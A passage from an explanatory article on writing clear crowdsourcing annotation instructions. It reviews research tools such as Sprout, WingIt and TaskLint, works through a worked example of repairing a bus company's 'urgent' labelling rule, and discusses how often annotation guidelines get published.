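| Pictures and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Ambiguous examples helped much more than random ones, but mainly when the requester wanted something workers would not have guessed. When "toy dog" had its usual meaning, accuracy was already 96% with random examples, and ambiguous examples hardly changed it.

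Tags worked slightly better than pictures, perhaps because a tag names the deciding feature, while a picture leaves workers to guess which feature matters. Example pictures helped a lot in the surgical task, where few annotators would have known what a coagulation sponge looks like. Workers probably needed pictures less here because most people can already imagine a robot dog.

The decisions also carried over to similar cases, so a requester doesn't have to find every hard case. In the task with wolves and foxes, teaching workers that robot dogs didn't count raised their accuracy at rejecting stuffed toys from 22% with random examples to between 89% and 100%, although they had seen no example of a stuffed toy.

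Wolves and foxes remained difficult, with 74% accuracy at best. The researchers suggest that workers need to know the differences between species. But a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would have given the right answer, so it seems more likely that workers resisted calling a wolf a dog.

The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The researchers acted as the requester and deliberately included many ambiguous images in the test, some of which the workers had found in their own searches.

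Finding useful cases also takes many people. Fifteen workers searching independently found only four useful kinds of ambiguity, and fifteen who could see earlier examples found five. The request also needed revision, because some workers in the pilot sent ambiguous pictures that had nothing to do with dogs.

### Grouping workers' confusions

A requester with hundreds of comments needs a way to sort them. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Sprout*, describe a tool that does this:

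1. Workers label a sample using the draft instructions, and the software picks out items that may be confusing, such as those they disagreed on.
2. Other workers say whether each of these items could have more than one correct answer under the instructions.
3. Workers who say yes add a rule that would settle the item. Those who say no turn it into a test question and explain the answer.
4. The software groups the suggestions and shows the requester the largest groups first. The requester then rewrites the instructions and chooses examples and test questions.

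One of the suggested categories for a task about birds was "is a toy bird". Workers also say how they would label the category, but Sprout discards their labels because only the requester can decide. If workers all think an item is clear but give conflicting answers, Sprout treats it as ambiguous. This catches misreadings that workers wouldn't report because they are sure of their answers.

Eleven students, most of whom had posted crowdsourcing tasks before, had 18 minutes to try Sprout on one task and 18 minutes to sort items by hand on another. The researchers had already collected feedback from three workers for each of 300 items. At 5 cents per response for images and 7 cents for websites, the feedback would cost $45 or $63, excluding platform fees and the initial labelling.

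Most of the students preferred Sprout, but the evidence that it improved their instructions is weak. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, rated the instructions without knowing which tool the students had used. On a task about cars, both gave instructions written with Sprout an average of 1.2 more points out of five. The paper calls this difference weakly significant, but most researchers would not call it significant at p = 0.11. The experts found no difference on a task about travel websites.

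Bragg and colleagues could not measure label accuracy because each student had a different idea of what should count as a car. One student wanted to explore the data alone first to avoid being influenced by the workers, which is sensible for requesters who haven't decided what they want.

### A test before the work starts

Sprout also uses the test questions for gated instruction, a method from Liu and colleagues' 2016 work on collecting training data for software that extracts facts from text. Workers go through an interactive tutorial and then take a test, and only those who pass can start the job. Sprout splits the test questions evenly between the tutorial and the test, up to a limit, and any left over become gold items.

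A gate checks workers' understanding before the job begins, while hidden gold items are mainly meant to catch careless work during it. Bragg and colleagues cite a large controlled study that concluded that training and screening workers well mattered more than other changes to the workflow, but their own experiment didn't measure how much the gate added.

As with gold items, a test made of randomly chosen questions may let through workers who think "urgent" means angry. The bus company's test should include calm reports of emergencies and angry complaints about trivial matters, because these workers will get them wrong.

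Training workers and requiring them to pass a test before labelling costs little per message when each worker labels many messages. At $12 an hour, three minutes of training and testing cost 60 cents per worker, which is 0.6 cents per message if the worker labels 100 messages and 6 cents if the worker labels only ten. The requester should also pay workers for their time if they fail the test.

A high failure rate may be caused by bad instructions rather than bad workers. In Rothwell's television task, far fewer workers failed the entry quiz when the rules were next to the boxes they applied to. A requester who only turned away those who failed would not have learned that the layout might be at fault.

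### Questions during the job

Some gaps in instructions appear only after a task launches. Manam and Quinn's WingIt system lets workers deal with them as they work. A worker who finds an ambiguity can ask a question and propose an answer, or edit the instructions directly. The worker then waits up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct the suggestion, or continues, assuming it is right. Later workers see the clarification too.

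In one example task, workers must find the release date of a Harry Potter film. They have to guess which film, country and date format the requester wants.

The researchers wrote 34 information-search tasks, planted 65 ambiguities in them, and randomly assigned 304 Mechanical Turk workers to one of five versions:

| What workers could do | Correct answers | Ambiguities that workers guessed correctly, of 65 |
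|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | Not applicable |
| Ask, then continue on their own guess | 41% | 13 |
| Edit, then continue on their own guess | 40% | 10 |
| Ask and wait for the requester | 63% | 25 |
| Edit and wait for the requester | 64% | 24 |

Workers could spot most of the gaps in the instructions but often couldn't guess how the requester would fill them. When they relied on their own guesses, the wrong ones became part of the instructions for the next worker and cancelled out the benefit of the right ones. Accuracy improved only when the requester answered their questions.

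The share of correct answers was about 1.5 times as high with a waiting requester as without one. The paper describes the results with a waiting requester as 2.5 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The median worker took 173 seconds when waiting for the requester and 136 seconds otherwise. Workers earned 40 cents for the task, plus a bonus of 10 cents for a correct guess or 5 cents for an incorrect one. The main drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer within three minutes for as long as the job runs. Editing was faster for workers than asking, but it gave the requester more to review because many workers also corrected grammar or rephrased sentences.

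Real requesters would probably see a smaller gain, because these tasks had nearly two planted ambiguities each, and the researchers who planted them also answered the questions.

### Software that checks the wording

Software can check draft instructions before any worker sees them. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) works like a spelling checker for ambiguity. If workers must enter a building's height but the instructions don't name a unit, the requester sees the question "In what units should height be entered?" The system combines 12 existing language tools and covers 19 of the 25 types of ambiguity on the researchers' list. It can't detect missing or incorrect steps, because that requires knowing how to do the task.

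Twenty people with no experience of designing crowdsourcing tasks each wrote instructions for three tasks, then revised them using TaskLint's warnings. They found 154 of the 330 warnings useful (47%), including 12 of the 15 about missing units, but only 1 of the 12 about place names and 1 of the 14 about contradictions. These figures don't measure how many ambiguities the software missed.

The researchers then gave the original or revised instructions to 439 Mechanical Turk workers. The odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions. If workers had answered 50% of questions correctly with the original instructions, this increase would bring them to 61%. Median completion time fell from 118 to 111 seconds.

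Some of this gain may come from requesters rereading their own text, because no comparison group revised the instructions without the warnings. The scoring may also have favoured TaskLint. Manam and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it matched a prepared answer sheet, so telling workers which unit or date format to use could be enough to make a wrong answer count as correct.

Nouri, Prakash and colleagues built a tool that scores a draft task description for eight common flaws (*Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment*, 2023). The requester revises the text and checks it again until the scores are good enough. In their tests, 65% of requesters rated the tool's information as highly or very highly helpful, and 76% of workers thought the revised descriptions were clearer overall. The tool's scores also generally improved,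 but this is weak evidence because requesters could see those scores while revising.

Nouri and colleagues published the tool's forerunner in 2021. It checked for seven flaws, and they judged that it could detect nearly all of them reasonably well. It learned from workers' ratings of 1,332 task descriptions, but those ratings were very noisy, which limits how precisely anyone can measure its success.

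Both tools for clarity flaws are designed to make descriptions seem clear to workers, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. In an example from Manam and colleagues, the instruction "Find the latitude and longitude of Washington" is easy to read, but one worker may look up the city and another the state.

### Pilots and language models in 2026

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (October 2026) describes a careful pilot. Ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items from each of seven datasets. The researchers collected the annotators' questions about definitions and borderline cases, gave everyone the same answers, and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of the 1,500 items in every dataset.

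The pilot added about 3,500 labels to the 52,500 in the main job, or roughly 7%. The whole project cost $4,078, about 7 cents per label. After the revisions, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.39 for a two-label task on medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing cases into 31 categories. There are no figures from before the revisions, so how much the pilot helped is unknown. The annotators had also taken part in the questions and answers, so newcomers who had only the revised document might agree less.

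The same study uses language models to find missing rules, but for AI annotators rather than people. When the AI annotators get an item wrong, a language model compares it with two similar items that they got right and writes a rule to tell the categories apart. The system keeps a rule only if it recurs, and reverses any change to the annotators' prompts that doesn't improve results on the current batch. Accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, counting a label as correct if at least two of the five people had chosen it.

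A requester could adapt such rules for human annotators, but the experiment didn't test this. The method also learns from people's existing labels, which makes it risky for repairing instructions. If most of the bus company's workers had marked angry messages as urgent, the model might write "angry messages are urgent" as a new rule. The requester should therefore decide whether each suggested rule is right before adding it to the instructions.

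Requesters can also test a draft without human labels by having several language models apply it and checking where they disagree. This is quick and cheap, but the models may share an assumption that people don't. They are also a poor test of length and layout, because they process the whole text, while a hurried worker may skip part of it.

### Repairing one rule

The bus company's instructions define an urgent message as one that reports an ongoing danger or a passenger who is still stranded. In a pilot, ten annotators label 50 messages and agree on almost all of them, but they split six to four on this one: "Left my insulin on the 42, got off at Mill Road ten minutes ago."

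The company asks the annotators for their reasons. Six chose "Urgent" because a person without insulin could be in danger. The other four took "danger" to mean something wrong with the bus, and assumed that lost property could wait until morning. Both readings fit the definition, so a majority vote would not tell the company which one it wants. It asks the night staff, who say they can radio the driver and want to see such messages at once, but not messages about items like umbrellas.

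The company drafts a rule: "Lost property is Not urgent unless it is medical." Since only 2% of messages are about lost property, it searches old messages for "left" and "lost", picks 20, and gives them to ten new annotators. They disagree about whether reading glasses and a hearing aid are medical. In another message, a passenger has left their house keys on the bus and can't get indoors. The new rule makes this "Not urgent", but the passenger may count as stranded under the old definition.

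After checking these cases with the night staff, the company replaces the rule and adds two examples:

> Lost medicine, including inhalers, is Urgent, and so are lost keys if the passenger cannot get indoors. All other lost property is Not urgent. For example, "Left my insulin on the 42" is Urgent, but "Left my reading glasses on the 42, can't see a THING!!!" is Not urgent.

Ten more annotators try the new version on another 20 messages. This time the company compares their labels with the night staff's decisions as well as with each other, because the annotators could all misread the instructions in the same way. If the labels match, the company adds a lost-property question to the entry test and relabels any earlier messages that the new rule affects.

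If each label takes ten seconds and annotators earn $12 an hour, the pilot and the two later rounds cost about $30 in wages. Most of the total cost comes from the time people spend writing the rule and asking the night staff.

### Publishing the instructions

Outsiders need the final instructions to interpret the labels. A researcher who finds a robot dog labelled "not a dog" can't tell whether the label is a mistake or follows a rule without seeing what the annotators were told. Developers who use the data also need to know, for example, how annotators treated partly hidden objects, in case their own system should treat them differently.

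Rädsch and colleagues checked all the competitions registered with MICCAI, the largest international society for medical image analysis, in the two years before their 2022 study. They found that 76% did not report any labelling instructions, even though the society's reporting guideline asks for them. Some of these presumably had instructions but didn't share them. Competitions attract a lot of attention, so the researchers expect less visible projects to report instructions even less often.

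Language researchers release their annotation guidelines more often than they used to, but still for fewer than half of tasks. In a June 2026 assessment of papers from 2018 to 2025, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found released guidelines for 34.1% of annotation tasks. The share rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025. A major group of conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022, but the team found no evidence that it caused a substantial immediate improvement in reporting overall.

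The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. When the team's annotators judged whether a paper had released its guidelines, they agreed on only 66% of tasks, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33. They were instructed to count guidelines as released only if there was a working link or some other way to get them, and enough detail to repeat the work. The language model that produced the large-scale figures was instructed to accept links that no longer worked, so the 34.1% may be too high. Readers can see this difference only because the team published both sets of instructions.
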